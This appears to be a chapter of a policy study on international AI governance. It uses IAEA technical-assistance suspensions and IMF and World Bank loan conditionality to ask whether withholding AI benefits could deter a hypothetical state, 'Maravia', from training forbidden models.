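The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the hospital problem for decades. Its technical cooperation programme gives member states equipment, training and expert advice, much of it for cancer treatment, farming and water supply. Four countries have lost some or all of this help: Israel, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The programme is a closer model for an AI coalition than American aid is, because the same international body delivers the benefits and inspects the recipients.

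### How the programme works

A government that wants help proposes a project to the Secretariat, the agency's staff in Vienna. If the staff think the project is sound, it goes to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, for approval. The agency then buys the equipment, sends experts and pays for local scientists to train abroad, so the recipient gets goods and skills but very little cash. A project can serve one country, a region or several regions.

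Member states pay for most of the IAEA's technical cooperation through voluntary contributions to a fund. In the early 2020s the fund's target was around 90 million euros a year for about 150 countries, or an average of roughly 600,000 euros each.

The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) lists a typical mix of technical cooperation projects under way in Iran in early 2007. The agency was helping Iran to test for foot-and-mouth disease, make radioactive drugs for cancer patients, study the groundwater around Tehran and choose a burial site for low-level waste. It was also advising on the safe start-up of the country's first power reactor, at Bushehr.

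### Who qualifies, and who can lose the help

The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article II, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. A recipient has to promise that the project itself will have no military use, but does not have to renounce nuclear weapons or accept *safeguards* (the agency's inspections and its accounting of nuclear material) at all its other sites. Argentina, Brazil, India and Israel were all members of the agency in 1981, though none was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

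Under Article XII, if inspectors report that a recipient has broken its safeguards obligations, the Board calls on it to remedy the breach and informs the Security Council. If the recipient does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may, but does not have to, cut or suspend its assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. Another article forbids the agency to attach political or military conditions to its help that are incompatible with the Statute.

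IAEA assistance is only loosely tied to nuclear restraint. Under the agency's Statute, a member that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes on more obligations it could break, but gains no stronger claim to assistance than a member that stays outside the treaty.

### Israel, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq then campaigned to have Israel expelled from the agency. The U.S. Department of State's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981) reports that American diplomats warned that if members suspended Israel, the United States would walk out of the agency's annual General Conference and reconsider its own participation. The warning persuaded enough wavering governments, many of them Latin American, to block the two-thirds majority Iraq needed.

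Iraq settled for a weaker measure than it had sought. On 26 September the conference voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to stop all technical assistance to Israel immediately. The resolution, the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre and Its Implications* (1981), also committed members to consider a year later whether to suspend Israel's membership rights if it had not by then opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

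The assistance was worth about $145,000 in 1980. In the basic case of the earlier calculation, the threat of losing that sum every year would deter a government from building a weapon only if it valued the weapon at less than about $4 million.

The vote also had a weak legal basis. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982), the American delegate argued that Israel was entitled to assistance as a member, and that the agency should judge proposals on technical merit and available money. In the same debate Britain, speaking for the European Community, pointed out that the Statute did not require a country to put all its facilities under safeguards. The State Department's analysts agreed that a lack of full safeguards was no ground for refusing assistance. Article XII did not cover Israel's air raid, because it dealt with breaches of safeguards.

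Israel's cabinet called the decision "arbitrary and immoral", according to JTA's *Israel condemns the IAEA for decision to suspend technical aid*, and Israel never opened all its facilities. Members called the decision a suspension, but it was closer to a revocation because the resolution named no condition for resuming the assistance. When the conference lifted it in September 1994, after thirteen years, the statement in the IAEA's *Restoration of Technical Assistance to Israel* (1994) referred to the Middle East peace process and recognised that assistance should in principle be available to every member. It did not suggest that Israel had met a demand. Israel's own draft, submitted two days earlier and published as the IAEA's *Restoration of Technical Assistance to Israel* (1994), pointed to the country's "continuous contribution" to the programme, since Israel had been paying into the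 fund while receiving nothing from it.

The IAEA may have lost more than Israel did. According to a 1982 United Nations record, the United States reduced its role in the agency and suspended its payments after a further dispute over the credentials of Israel's delegation.

### Iraq, 1990

Iraq lost its IAEA technical assistance because it invaded Kuwait. On 6 August 1990 the Security Council imposed broad sanctions, which stopped the agency's projects in Iraq. The IAEA Board of Governors did not find Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement until 18 July 1991, more than eleven months later.

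The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) shows how the breach was discovered. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to visit any site that a special commission named. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had nothing relevant to report. In late June, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and moved equipment away, but the inspectors had photographs. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to a large secret uranium enrichment programme. The agency later reported that Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities.

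Threatening to withdraw assistance could not have stopped Iraq's weapons programme. The IAEA did not know about the breach while Iraq was receiving help, and by the time it found out, the help had stopped for another reason. The Board could condemn Iraq and report it to the Security Council, but it had no projects left to suspend. War and the new inspections ended the programme.

### North Korea, 1994

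North Korea had declared some separated plutonium, but inspectors could not tell whether the true amount was grams or kilograms. Measuring selected fuel rods from its small reactor at Nyongbyon could have helped settle the question by showing whether the country had removed fuel before. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting inspectors select and secure the rods they needed. By early June, inspectors had permanently lost the chance to make those measurements, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994).

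On 10 June, the Board suspended all non-medical assistance under Article XII. By then, North Korea could no longer undo the act that had provoked the penalty. It replied the same day that it would no longer guarantee the continuity of safeguards and would ask the only two inspectors in the country to leave (Whitaker, *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*, 1994). Three days later, it left the agency. In a diplomatic note, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), it blamed the Board's "sanctions" for making normal relations impossible.

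North Korea's safeguards agreement remained legally in force after it left the agency. The inspectors also stayed, after former US president Jimmy Carter had spoken to North Korea's leader. But that summer North Korea let them do little more than replace seals, maintain cameras and watch the reactor. It barred them from two fuel facilities and gave its withdrawal from the agency as one reason for refusing inspections it had accepted in February. In September it let inspectors back into both facilities, citing progress in its talks with the United States, with which it later made its first nuclear deal.

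The earlier calculation assumes that cutting off benefits does not change the detection rate. North Korea responded to losing a small benefit by restricting inspectors, which made any further breach harder to detect. It had been obstructing inspections for more than a year before the suspension, so the Board's decision cannot fully explain the restrictions. Still, a provider that also runs the inspections has to consider how much access it might lose by cutting off benefits.

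### Iran's 55 projects

Iran's case was much more orderly. In December 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, the Security Council passed resolution 1737. It allowed the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to continue only for food, agriculture, medicine, safety or "other humanitarian purposes", or where a project related directly to light-water reactors such as Bushehr. The agency could not give any help connected with enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water.

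The Secretariat then checked each of the 55 projects open to Iran against this test. It had to define some terms itself, taking "safety" to mean directly protecting people and the environment from radiation, and "humanitarian" to mean meeting basic human needs.

| Decision | National | Regional | Interregional | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 | Drugs for cancer treatment |
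| Screen each activity | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | General training in nuclear science |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | Planning for future nuclear power stations |

The Board approved the cuts by consensus on 8 March 2007. UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* reported 22 suspended projects, a total that combines the 10 that stopped with the 12 that were screened.

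The stopped projects had little to do with bombs. One would have taught Iranians to use radiation to strengthen the plastic coating on cables, but its purpose was industrial, which was not a permitted purpose. Three of the regional projects were about management and planning. The IAEA continued to help start up the Bushehr reactor because this work concerned safety and the Security Council had exempted light-water reactors. A test based on permitted purposes is easier to apply than one based on military value, since officials do not have to guess how an engineer might use what he learns. But it also stops some harmless work and lets the recipient keep most of its benefits.

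While waiting for the Board's decision, officials had also held back individual items within projects: three fellowships, one training course place and fifteen purchases or shipments. These were small losses for a country building an enrichment industry.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told reporters that none of the projects were related to enrichment and that enrichment would continue as planned, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). His statement served Iran's interests, since it also implied that Iran had not misused the help. Some Board members had wanted a history of past projects to find out whether it had, but Lewis (2007) noted in *What's One TC Project Among Friends?* that the Secretariat's report did not provide one. Iran continued enriching, as Soltanieh had said it would.

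Under Resolution 1737, the cuts to Iran's technical cooperation could at least end if it complied. The restrictions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the IAEA (2025) noted that they would apply again from 28 September 2025. A year later, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

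In November 2006, the Board had already declined to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Iran had described the request as a safety project. Refusing a new project is less likely to provoke a dispute over rights than withdrawing an existing one, because it takes nothing away from the recipient. The Board approved other Iranian requests in the same round, and Lewis counted six of them in the Secretariat's report. Within four months, the new test had stopped two of the six and put a third under screening.

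### Does the help make weapons programmes more likely?

Besides having little value as a threat, the agency's assistance may encourage countries to seek nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) compared data on technical cooperation projects since 1972 with countries' decisions to seek these weapons. They expected some projects to make a weapons programme cheaper, and therefore more attractive, and they looked separately at help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel. Countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to seek weapons, an effect that Brown and Kaplow describe as both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

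The finding does not establish that the help caused the programmes, because governments choose which projects to request. A government that has privately decided it may want a bomb one day will probably ask for fuel-cycle training first, because it can get that training openly. Fuel-cycle projects would then predict weapons programmes even if the training influenced no one's decision. Statistical controls for rivalry or wealth reduce this problem, but no data set records what leaders privately intended.

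Weapons programmes are also rare, so any estimate depends on a small number of countries, and even a large relative effect can mean a small risk. If fuel-cycle help doubled the rate of about 0.2 percent a year that Miller found for countries without nuclear energy programmes, a new weapons programme would still start in only about one country-year in 250.

Matthew Fuhrmann had reached a similar conclusion about direct cooperation between governments. In a 2009 article, "Spreading Temptation", he argued that civilian nuclear cooperation gives a country materials and expertise it could use for weapons, and makes its leaders more confident that a weapons programme would succeed. His conclusion is broader than Brown and Kaplow's because he thinks even routine cooperation has, on average, encouraged proliferation. Governments also choose their nuclear partners, so there is the same doubt about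 whether the cooperation caused the proliferation.

Other scholars disagree, and Hymans (2011) describes the range of their results in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. Matthew Kroenig blames only sensitive exports such as reprocessing technology. Philipp Bleek found no support for either Kroenig or Fuhrmann, and in some of his models countries that received civilian help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe the help could have had this effect and suspected that his models had left something out.

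Hymans thinks technical cooperation could hinder a weapons programme. He objects to what he calls the "give-get" model, which assumes that whatever a supplier gives goes to the recipient's weapons programme. Building a bomb takes years of committed work by scientists, and cooperation changes their options. Hymans draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit), complain (voice) or stay and obey (loyalty). A physicist with colleagues and job prospects abroad is better able to emigrate or argue with the leadership than one who has never left the country.

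Hymans's test case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and several European states when suppliers imposed few controls. If foreign help reliably produced bombs, Yugoslavia should have come close to building one. Hymans argues that the foreign connections made its scientists more likely to leave or to resist the regime's plans, and that this hastened the programme's collapse. Yugoslavia is only one case, and he accepts that foreign help advanced weapons programmes elsewhere.

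These results conflict less than they seem to. Brown and Kaplow studied whether governments begin to seek weapons, while Hymans focuses mainly on whether they can finish. Fuel-cycle help could tempt more leaders to start a programme and also make their scientists harder to keep. That would offer little reassurance to anyone running an AI agreement. If Maravia's engineers trained in the provider's laboratories, some would stay abroad and weaken any secret project at home, but the provider could not count on those being the engineers the project most needed.

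### Why the programme gave so little leverage

None of the four suspensions made a country give up a nuclear activity. This is partly a selection effect, like the one in Miller's sanctions data. But the amounts were so small that the threat is unlikely to have deterred many governments. Pakistan kept its weapons programme when it lost American aid in 1990, and that year's aid was about 4,000 times what Israel had been getting from the agency.

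The agency also exempts the help that people would miss most, so it threatens to withdraw only part of a benefit that was already small. When it suspended assistance to North Korea, it exempted medical assistance, and Iran kept its projects for cancer drugs, animal disease and clean water. If Iran had valued all 55 projects equally, the ten that stopped would have been 18 percent of the total value, and stopping the 12 screened projects entirely as well would have raised the loss only to 40 percent.

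Most members regard the assistance as a right, which makes a cut-off less likely. The American delegate made this point in 1981, and it appeared again in the 1994 statement that restored Israel's assistance. In 2007, developing countries voted for the cuts to Iran on the director general's recommendation, but worried that they would set a precedent for political interference in their own projects. Of the four suspensions, only North Korea's came through the Statute's own procedure. Iraq's and Iran's resulted from Security Council action, and Israel's followed an air raid that the procedure did not cover. A government considering a secret weapons programme could reasonably expect to keep its projects for years.

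That expectation also makes the programme attractive to join. A hospital that gets radiotherapy equipment through the agency has little reason to fear that a change of government in Washington will end its training courses. The programme therefore offers recipients much more assurance than a hosted AI model would, but it also gives the provider much less leverage.

Being stricter would not have given the IAEA much more leverage, because most of what it provides is knowledge. The Statute lets the Board ask for materials and equipment back, but the Board cannot recover what a visiting fellow has learned. In 1981, 1994 and 2007 the agency stopped further help and left everything already delivered in place. By contrast, the United States had leverage over Taiwan through nuclear fuel, which a power station uses up and has to keep buying.

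## IMF and World Bank evidence on whether aid buys policy change

The IAEA's programme was too small to show what a provider could achieve with much more money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have attached conditions to billions of dollars of loans for decades. Their records are relevant to an AI bargain as evidence on both whether recipients change their behaviour because of the conditions and whether providers stop paying when recipients break them.

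### How a conditional loan works

A government that wants an IMF loan describes its planned policies in a letter of intent. The Fund then pays most of the money in instalments, or *tranches*, each released when the government has taken a stated step. The IMF's guide to its conditions sorts them by how strictly they bind. A government must complete "prior actions" before it gets any money or passes a review. "Performance criteria" are targets for numbers it controls, such as a ceiling on borrowing from the central bank. "Structural benchmarks" are reforms that are hard to measure, such as restructuring state-owned companies.

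The IMF's Executive Board reviews each programme periodically. When a government misses a performance criterion, the Board can grant a waiver if it believes the programme will still succeed, perhaps because the miss was small or the government is already correcting it. A missed benchmark does not need a waiver. If the Board cannot complete a review, the IMF withholds the next tranche until the two sides settle their differences. The interruption becomes permanent if the programme lapses first.

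Egypt's current programme shows how flexible the IMF's timetable can be. The Board approved a 46-month loan in December 2022 and later extended it to December 2026. In February 2026 it completed the fifth and sixth reviews together, which released $2 billion at once, plus $273 million from a second facility (IMF 2026). The combined payment was less than 4 percent of Egypt's reserves, which were then about $59 billion. A government in that position may care more about the Board's approval, which private lenders watch, than about the money itself.

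The World Bank's adjustment loans, which became common in the 1980s, worked much the same way. The Bank lent money to support reforms, such as lower tariffs or the sale of state firms, and tied conditions to successive tranches.

### Do the conditions change policy?

The best-known study of these loans, Dollar and Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), covers programmes that ended between 1980 and 1995. It uses verdicts from the Bank's evaluation department, which reported to the Bank's board and not to the managers who made the loans. The evaluators judged whether reform had happened, since a government can meet many trivial conditions without changing much, and they failed 36 percent of the programmes. Their verdicts are partly subjective, but inflation and budget deficits fell more after the programmes they passed than after those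 they failed.

Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data for 182 loans.

| Average for each group | 117 successful programmes | 65 failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Elected governments | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff-weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

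The successful programmes had no more conditions than the failures and hardly any more money. The borrowers' politics differed much more. Dollar and Svensson estimate that a newly elected government had about a 95 percent chance of carrying out its reforms, compared with 65 percent for an authoritarian leader who had already ruled for 13 years. Predictions based only on the borrowers' politics were right for 75 percent of programmes, which is only modestly better than the 64 percent or so that would come from predicting success every time.

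Bank staff spent more time supervising loans that were already going wrong, so the link between supervision and failure doesn't show that supervision does harm. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson used only the variation in staff time explained by factors that had no bearing on success, such as the borrower's region and population. Neither preparation nor supervision then had a statistically detectable effect, but this method made the margins of error roughly three times wider. Dollar and Svensson therefore found no evidence that more effort by the Bank helps, but their results don't rule it out.

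Dollar and Svensson also could not test whether the loans themselves caused reform, because every programme in their data included a loan. Two-thirds of the programmes succeeded, but nobody knows how many of those governments would have reformed without the money. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, whom they cite, argued that aid had helped committed reformers keep public support. Dollar and Svensson suggest that a loan may also help a willing government commit itself to reform, as joining the World Trade Organization does. A Maravian president who already favoured restraint could use an AI agreement in this way, so that the country would lose benefits if the defence ministry or a successor restarted the national programme.

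Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers is harder still, because countries usually go to the IMF in a crisis and would probably do worse than others for a while with or without a loan. Newer research tries to account for why countries borrow before estimating the loan's effect. Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed this work in *The International Monetary Fund* and concluded that much of the conventional wisdom about the Fund was wrong. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a more recent review of 21 studies by Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, reports that programmes have become better at raising growth but still struggle to change what borrowers export, which is often why those countries run short of foreign currency.

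The Fund's own review of its programmes from 2018 to 2024, which its Board finished in September 2026, found mixed results. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, countries that took timely and sustained measures rebuilt their financial reserves, while repeated shocks and implementation failures kept others from recovering. Because the period included the pandemic, it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to governments breaking their promises. The Board responded by asking for fewer, more essential conditions and a regular assessment at the end of each programme.

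### Do lenders stop paying?

Pakistan took 22 adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank between 1970 and 1997. Each loan required a smaller budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at about 7 percent of national income. The lenders kept making new loans anyway, so they were not strictly enforcing the condition.

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, looked for the same pattern across some 200 adjustment programmes. He found no relationship between the share of the promised money that lenders paid out during each programme and whether the government carried out the agreed reforms. All the governments had already been granted loans, so differences between borrowers and non-borrowers cannot explain the result. Svensson later called this evidence preliminary. A sensible lender might also keep paying a government whose reforms failed because of a drought or a fall in export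 prices, which would make enforcement look weaker than it was.

Dollar and Svensson report that almost all adjustment loans were paid out in full, even when borrowers had not met the conditions. Ignorance is not a good explanation for this, because failed programmes received almost 50% more supervision than successful ones, which suggests that staff knew which loans were in trouble while there was still time to act. They responded with more meetings and advice.

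The IMF does interrupt programmes, so its threats are not empty. But in a 2005 review, it found mixed results on how firmly it had enforced conditions since adopting new guidelines in 2002. Permanent interruptions had become less common, while temporary ones had not. Waivers for structural conditions were as frequent as before overall, and more frequent in its ordinary, non-concessional lending. Governments had become better at completing the waived reforms later, however, so some of these waivers were deadline extensions.

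Later programmes did not clearly do better. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) covered programmes from September 2011 to the end of 2017, and Ommey Nahida of the charity Christian Aid points out that it found completion rates had worsened. The lower rate alone does not show whether the Fund had become stricter, borrowers had become less compliant or their economies had suffered more shocks.

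### Borrowers with powerful friends

Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, found that the Fund suspended programmes for less time after breaches by influential countries. He used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000, and measured each country's influence by the American aid it received, its membership of organisations of former colonies, and how it voted at the United Nations. Stone attributes the shorter suspensions to rich governments intervening on these countries' behalf.

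The same countries also had more suspensions, because they broke their conditions more often. Suppose that over three years a US ally breaks its conditions three times and loses two months of payments each time, while a country with no patron breaks them once and loses a year of payments. The ally loses half as many months of payments, but a count of suspensions would make the Fund look harder on US allies. Monthly data avoid this mistake, and they also suggest that borrowers respond to expected leniency by breaking their conditions more often.

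Influence is still hard to separate from other ways allies differ, such as having stronger economies or better negotiators. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland avoided much of this problem by studying countries that held temporary seats on the UN Security Council. These seats change hands every two years, partly by regional rotation, so a country can become useful to the major powers for reasons that have little to do with its economy. In data on 314 IMF programmes between 1992 and 2008, countries on the Council received about 30 percent fewer conditions than others. This measures how lenient the IMF was when it set conditions, whereas Stone measured how leniently it enforced them.

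Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques find that countries aligned with the Fund's Western shareholders still tend to get loans with less stringent conditions. An AI coalition would also have allies it was inclined to favour. If Maravia hosted an American air base or held a swing vote on export controls, its government could reasonably expect a shorter suspension than a country with neither.

### Why lenders keep paying

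Friendship explains only part of the pattern, since lenders have also kept paying borrowers with few powerful patrons.

Part of the reason is how aid agencies reward their staff. Svensson (2006) observes in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* that taxpayers in rich countries cannot see what their aid achieves abroad, while the people it is meant to help cannot vote for the politicians who approve it. Those politicians therefore compete over how much they give, and agencies try to spend their whole budget. Only 2 percent of people interviewed at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Many of its country departments paid out as much as 40 percent of their annual budget in the final two months. By the time evaluators judge a project, the official who approved it has usually moved to another job.

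The way agencies set their budgets makes this worse. Headquarters or parliament first assigns a sum to a country, and an official later decides whether to release it. If the official refuses, the money usually can't go to a more deserving country, and the department may get a smaller budget next year. Refusing also angers the recipient government, and the official has no visible gain to show for it.

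Concern for the poor creates a different problem, the *Samaritan's dilemma*. A helper who cannot bear to withhold help gives the recipient less reason to help itself. Suppose a donor gives a country 10 a year while many of its people are poor and 4 once they are not. A government that reduces poverty then loses 6 a year in aid, as well as the political support it loses by making the reforms. A threat to stop aid unless the government reforms would solve the problem if the government believed it, but the government knows that the donor would hate to cut aid while people are hungry. Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* models this problem and finds preliminary support in aid data. *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that, in theory, conditions can survive even when a donor has little power to commit itself.

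Lenders also have earlier loans to protect. If a country owes the Bank 80 and needs another 20 to keep up its repayments, refusing the 20 may trigger a default on the 80. The Bank may therefore prefer to lend the 20 even if the borrower has broken every condition, and next year it will have 100 at risk. The more it has lent, the weaker its threat to withhold money becomes. Grants have the opposite effect, because they make the recipient more dependent without giving the donor anything to lose.

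Private companies can have the same effect. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement (2004)* models an aid-financed contract between a recipient and a company from the donor country. The company would lose the contract if the aid stopped, so it lobbies the donor to keep paying. A recipient that foresees this gives the contract to a company that will lobby, which may spare the recipient from carrying out unpopular reforms. The result is theoretical, but it depends only on each party protecting its income and does not require corruption or sentiment.

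### Paying for results instead of promises

If lenders won't punish broken promises, they could reward what governments have already done instead of paying for promises. Dollar and Svensson recommend a version of this, in which donors look for governments that are already reforming, because donors seem unable to make unwilling governments reform.

Svensson's 2003 proposal tries to change the donor's incentives too. A donor would commit 500 to Maravia and four similar countries as a group, rather than promising 100 to each, and divide it according to how well each had performed. An official who withheld money from one country could then give it to another, so enforcing the conditions would no longer leave the budget unspent. Comparing the five would also help the donor judge whether a country had acted in bad faith or just been unlucky. If a fall in commodity prices hurt all of them equally,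 a country that did much worse than the rest would probably have done so because of its own choices.

Making recipients compete for aid has drawbacks. They might agree among themselves to do as little as possible, they could no longer be sure how much money they would receive, and managers who lost their discretion would resist the change. Svensson replies that a donor could put only part of its aid into the competition.

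The United States tried paying for past performance on a large scale when Congress created the Millennium Challenge Corporation in 2004. The corporation scored poor countries on published indicators from outside organisations, such as measures of corruption, immunisation and inflation, and compared each country with others at a similar income level. Countries that scored well enough became eligible for large grants, usually lasting five years. American diplomats could not easily change the scores because outside organisations produced the indicators, but the corporation's board still chose among the countries that qualified.

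Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher tested whether the prospect of a grant reduced corruption. They compared changes over time in countries that could hope to qualify with changes in countries that could not, which removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups. Control of corruption improved soon after the United States announced the scheme, before it had paid out much money. The effect then weakened, which they attribute to growing uncertainty about the timing and size of the grants. So a reward for past performance can change policy, but only while governments expect to receive it.

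The corporation also carried out some of its threats, ending its grants to Madagascar in 2009 and Mali in 2012 after coups. These were easy cases to enforce because coups are public and hard to dispute, and neither country was a major customer or military partner of the United States.

The advice to pick willing reformers transfers badly to AI. A development agency that funds twenty sincere reformers and ignores everyone else spends its money well. An AI coalition that did the same would give benefits to countries that had no wish to build a forbidden model and leave out the few that did. The coalition needs to influence reluctant governments, and conditional lending has its weakest record with them.

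### Would an AI provider be firmer?

A limit on training is simpler to comply with than an economic reform. A finance minister may sincerely try to cut the deficit and fail because parliament rebels or the harvest is poor, but a bad harvest would not cause a government to start a forbidden training run. Maravia's government would need enough control over its own companies and laboratories to keep them within the limit, but it would not have to rebuild its tax system.

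The breach is also easier to define. If inspectors establish that a run used 10^26 operations when the limit was 10^25, the provider doesn't need evaluators to decide whether Maravia has broadly honoured the agreement. This applies mainly to runs in data centres that inspectors can enter. For a suspected hidden site, they may have only a satellite image and an unexplained shipment of chips, and a provider that doesn't want to act could call that evidence inconclusive.

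Clearer evidence may not be enough to make a provider withdraw benefits, though. The Bank's staff seem to have known which adjustment loans were failing, and paid anyway. The danger to the provider itself would matter more. A failed tariff reform in Zambia mostly hurts Zambians, whereas a government that fears a rival's forbidden model is itself under threat, and so has a much stronger reason to act than an aid official does. But American presidents also had reason to fear a Pakistani bomb, and they still gave the war in Afghanistan priority.

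Commercial sales could make an AI provider more reluctant than an aid agency to cut off a country. Baldwin's account of promises implies that a donor saves money when it ends a subsidy. But if Maravia pays full price and the provider's companies earn a profit of 5 a year from its contracts, a cut-off would cost them that profit. They would lobby against it, and Maravia could choose its suppliers for their connections in Washington. If those companies had also borrowed money to build data centres in Maravia, they would be in the same position as the lender with 80 at risk.

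How much a provider loses depends on which benefit it withdraws. While chips are scarce, a cloud company that stops renting to Maravia can rent the same machines to someone else, perhaps at the same price. Svensson wanted his competition to work the same way, with aid withheld from one recipient becoming available to another. But if a company that hosts a model has computing power to spare, it could already serve other customers without cutting off Maravia, so it loses Maravia's subscription revenue without gaining capacity it needs.

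The basic calculation assumed that the provider always acts when inspectors find a project. Now suppose it acts with probability c and otherwise lets the project continue. The yearly risk to Maravia falls from p to p × c. At p = 0.5, a provider that acts on only two discoveries in five (c = 0.4) lowers the threshold from 201 years of benefits to 27.5. Perfect inspections would not make up for a provider that acts less often. With p at 1 and c at 0.2, the threshold is again 27.5 years.

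Even that assumes the provider decides anew each year, but reluctance that comes from a military alliance or a large contract is likely to last. If Maravia thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the provider will act in the first year, and that otherwise it never will, the threshold falls to 13.4, the same as when inspectors could find only one hidden site in five.

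## Why recipients doubt that benefits will last

Lenders often keep paying governments that have broken their promises. A provider can also make the opposite mistake and cut off a recipient that has kept its promise. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if the target is also assured, perhaps tacitly, that it will not be harmed if it complies. If Maravia expects to lose its benefits whatever it does, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to comply.

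Even modest doubt greatly weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten yearly chance of an undeserved cut-off nearly halved the value of the benefits. In the basic case, the same chance reduces the largest W that the threat can deter from 27.5 to 10.9. Abolishing inspections instead would reduce it only slightly further, to 10. If Maravia puts the yearly chance at one in two, the threshold is about 1, so it would cheat for a model worth little more than a single year's benefits.

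### Concessions that weaken the side that makes them

Maravia has a particular reason for doubt, because what it gives up is also what made the provider willing to offer benefits. Fearon (1996) studied such disputes in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Powell (2006) gives the example of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938. Czechoslovakia lost its fortified border regions there, and Germany occupied the Czech lands less than six months later, when they were much harder to defend.

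Suppose the coalition would lose 8 a year if Maravia resumed its AI programme, and the benefits cost the coalition 2 a year to supply. As long as Maravia can resume at any time, the benefits are worth supplying, because the coalition pays 2 to avoid losing 8. Ten years later, Maravia has scrapped its data centre and its engineers have left. A new programme would have perhaps a one in ten chance of succeeding, so stopping the benefits would expose the coalition to an expected loss of only 0.8 a year, for a net saving of 1.2.

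The coalition may be sincere when it signs, but a later government will decide whether to keep paying, based on the costs and benefits at that time. Spaniel's explanation of why providers keep paying also fails here, because it depends on the recipient being able to start building if the payments stop.

### The assurance dilemma

A provider can deepen these doubts by trying to look tough. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable make its promise not to punish less believable. For example, a licence for Maravia's chips that expires every week allows a faster cut-off than one that lasts 90 days, but it also gives a hostile official 52 chances a year to refuse renewal instead of four.

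By various counts, American threats have succeeded in only 18 to 31 percent of cases. Pauly attributes part of this record to weak assurances. He argues that American strength can be a handicap because weak countries doubt that anything would restrain Washington after they gave in. The selection effect in Miller's sanctions data may also lower the success rate. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that the credibility of a state's assurances depends on its reputation for restraint as well as on its power. Other governments will therefore judge an AI provider partly by how it has treated previous recipients, and by episodes such as the American suspension of two models in June 2026.

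A state that meets one demand may still be punished over another. If the coalition could stop Maravia's model access over a training run, a tariff or a vote at the United Nations, keeping to the training limit would only partly protect that access. Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. According to Pauly, Saddam Hussein came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The remedy is to tie each penalty to one demand, so that meeting the demand ends the penalty.

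The person who makes the promise may also not control everyone who can break it. Maravia might satisfy the White House and still lose access because of Congress, a regulator or the company that runs the model. The provider would need to decide in advance which of them is allowed to stop the benefits.

Confessing is as risky for a third party to such a bargain as for its signatories, because an admission can be used as evidence for further punishment. Maravia might want to report an old training run that went over the limit but fear being expelled for doing so. If inspectors told Maravia that they already knew about the run, it would risk less by admitting to it. Telling Maravia this would help the coalition only if it were willing to reveal some of what its inspectors can detect.

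### A bargain that keeps the laggard in the race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for an agreement that neither side would want to break, even with no court or outside power to enforce it. Their model, which they describe as preliminary, has two countries, a leader and a laggard. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts the paper, lists no later version.

In each period, each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that hurts both countries. The country that knows more then decides how many of its discoveries to share with the laggard. It has already tested these, so the laggard can use them without risking an accident. At some unknown point, a new discovery will bring *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the game.

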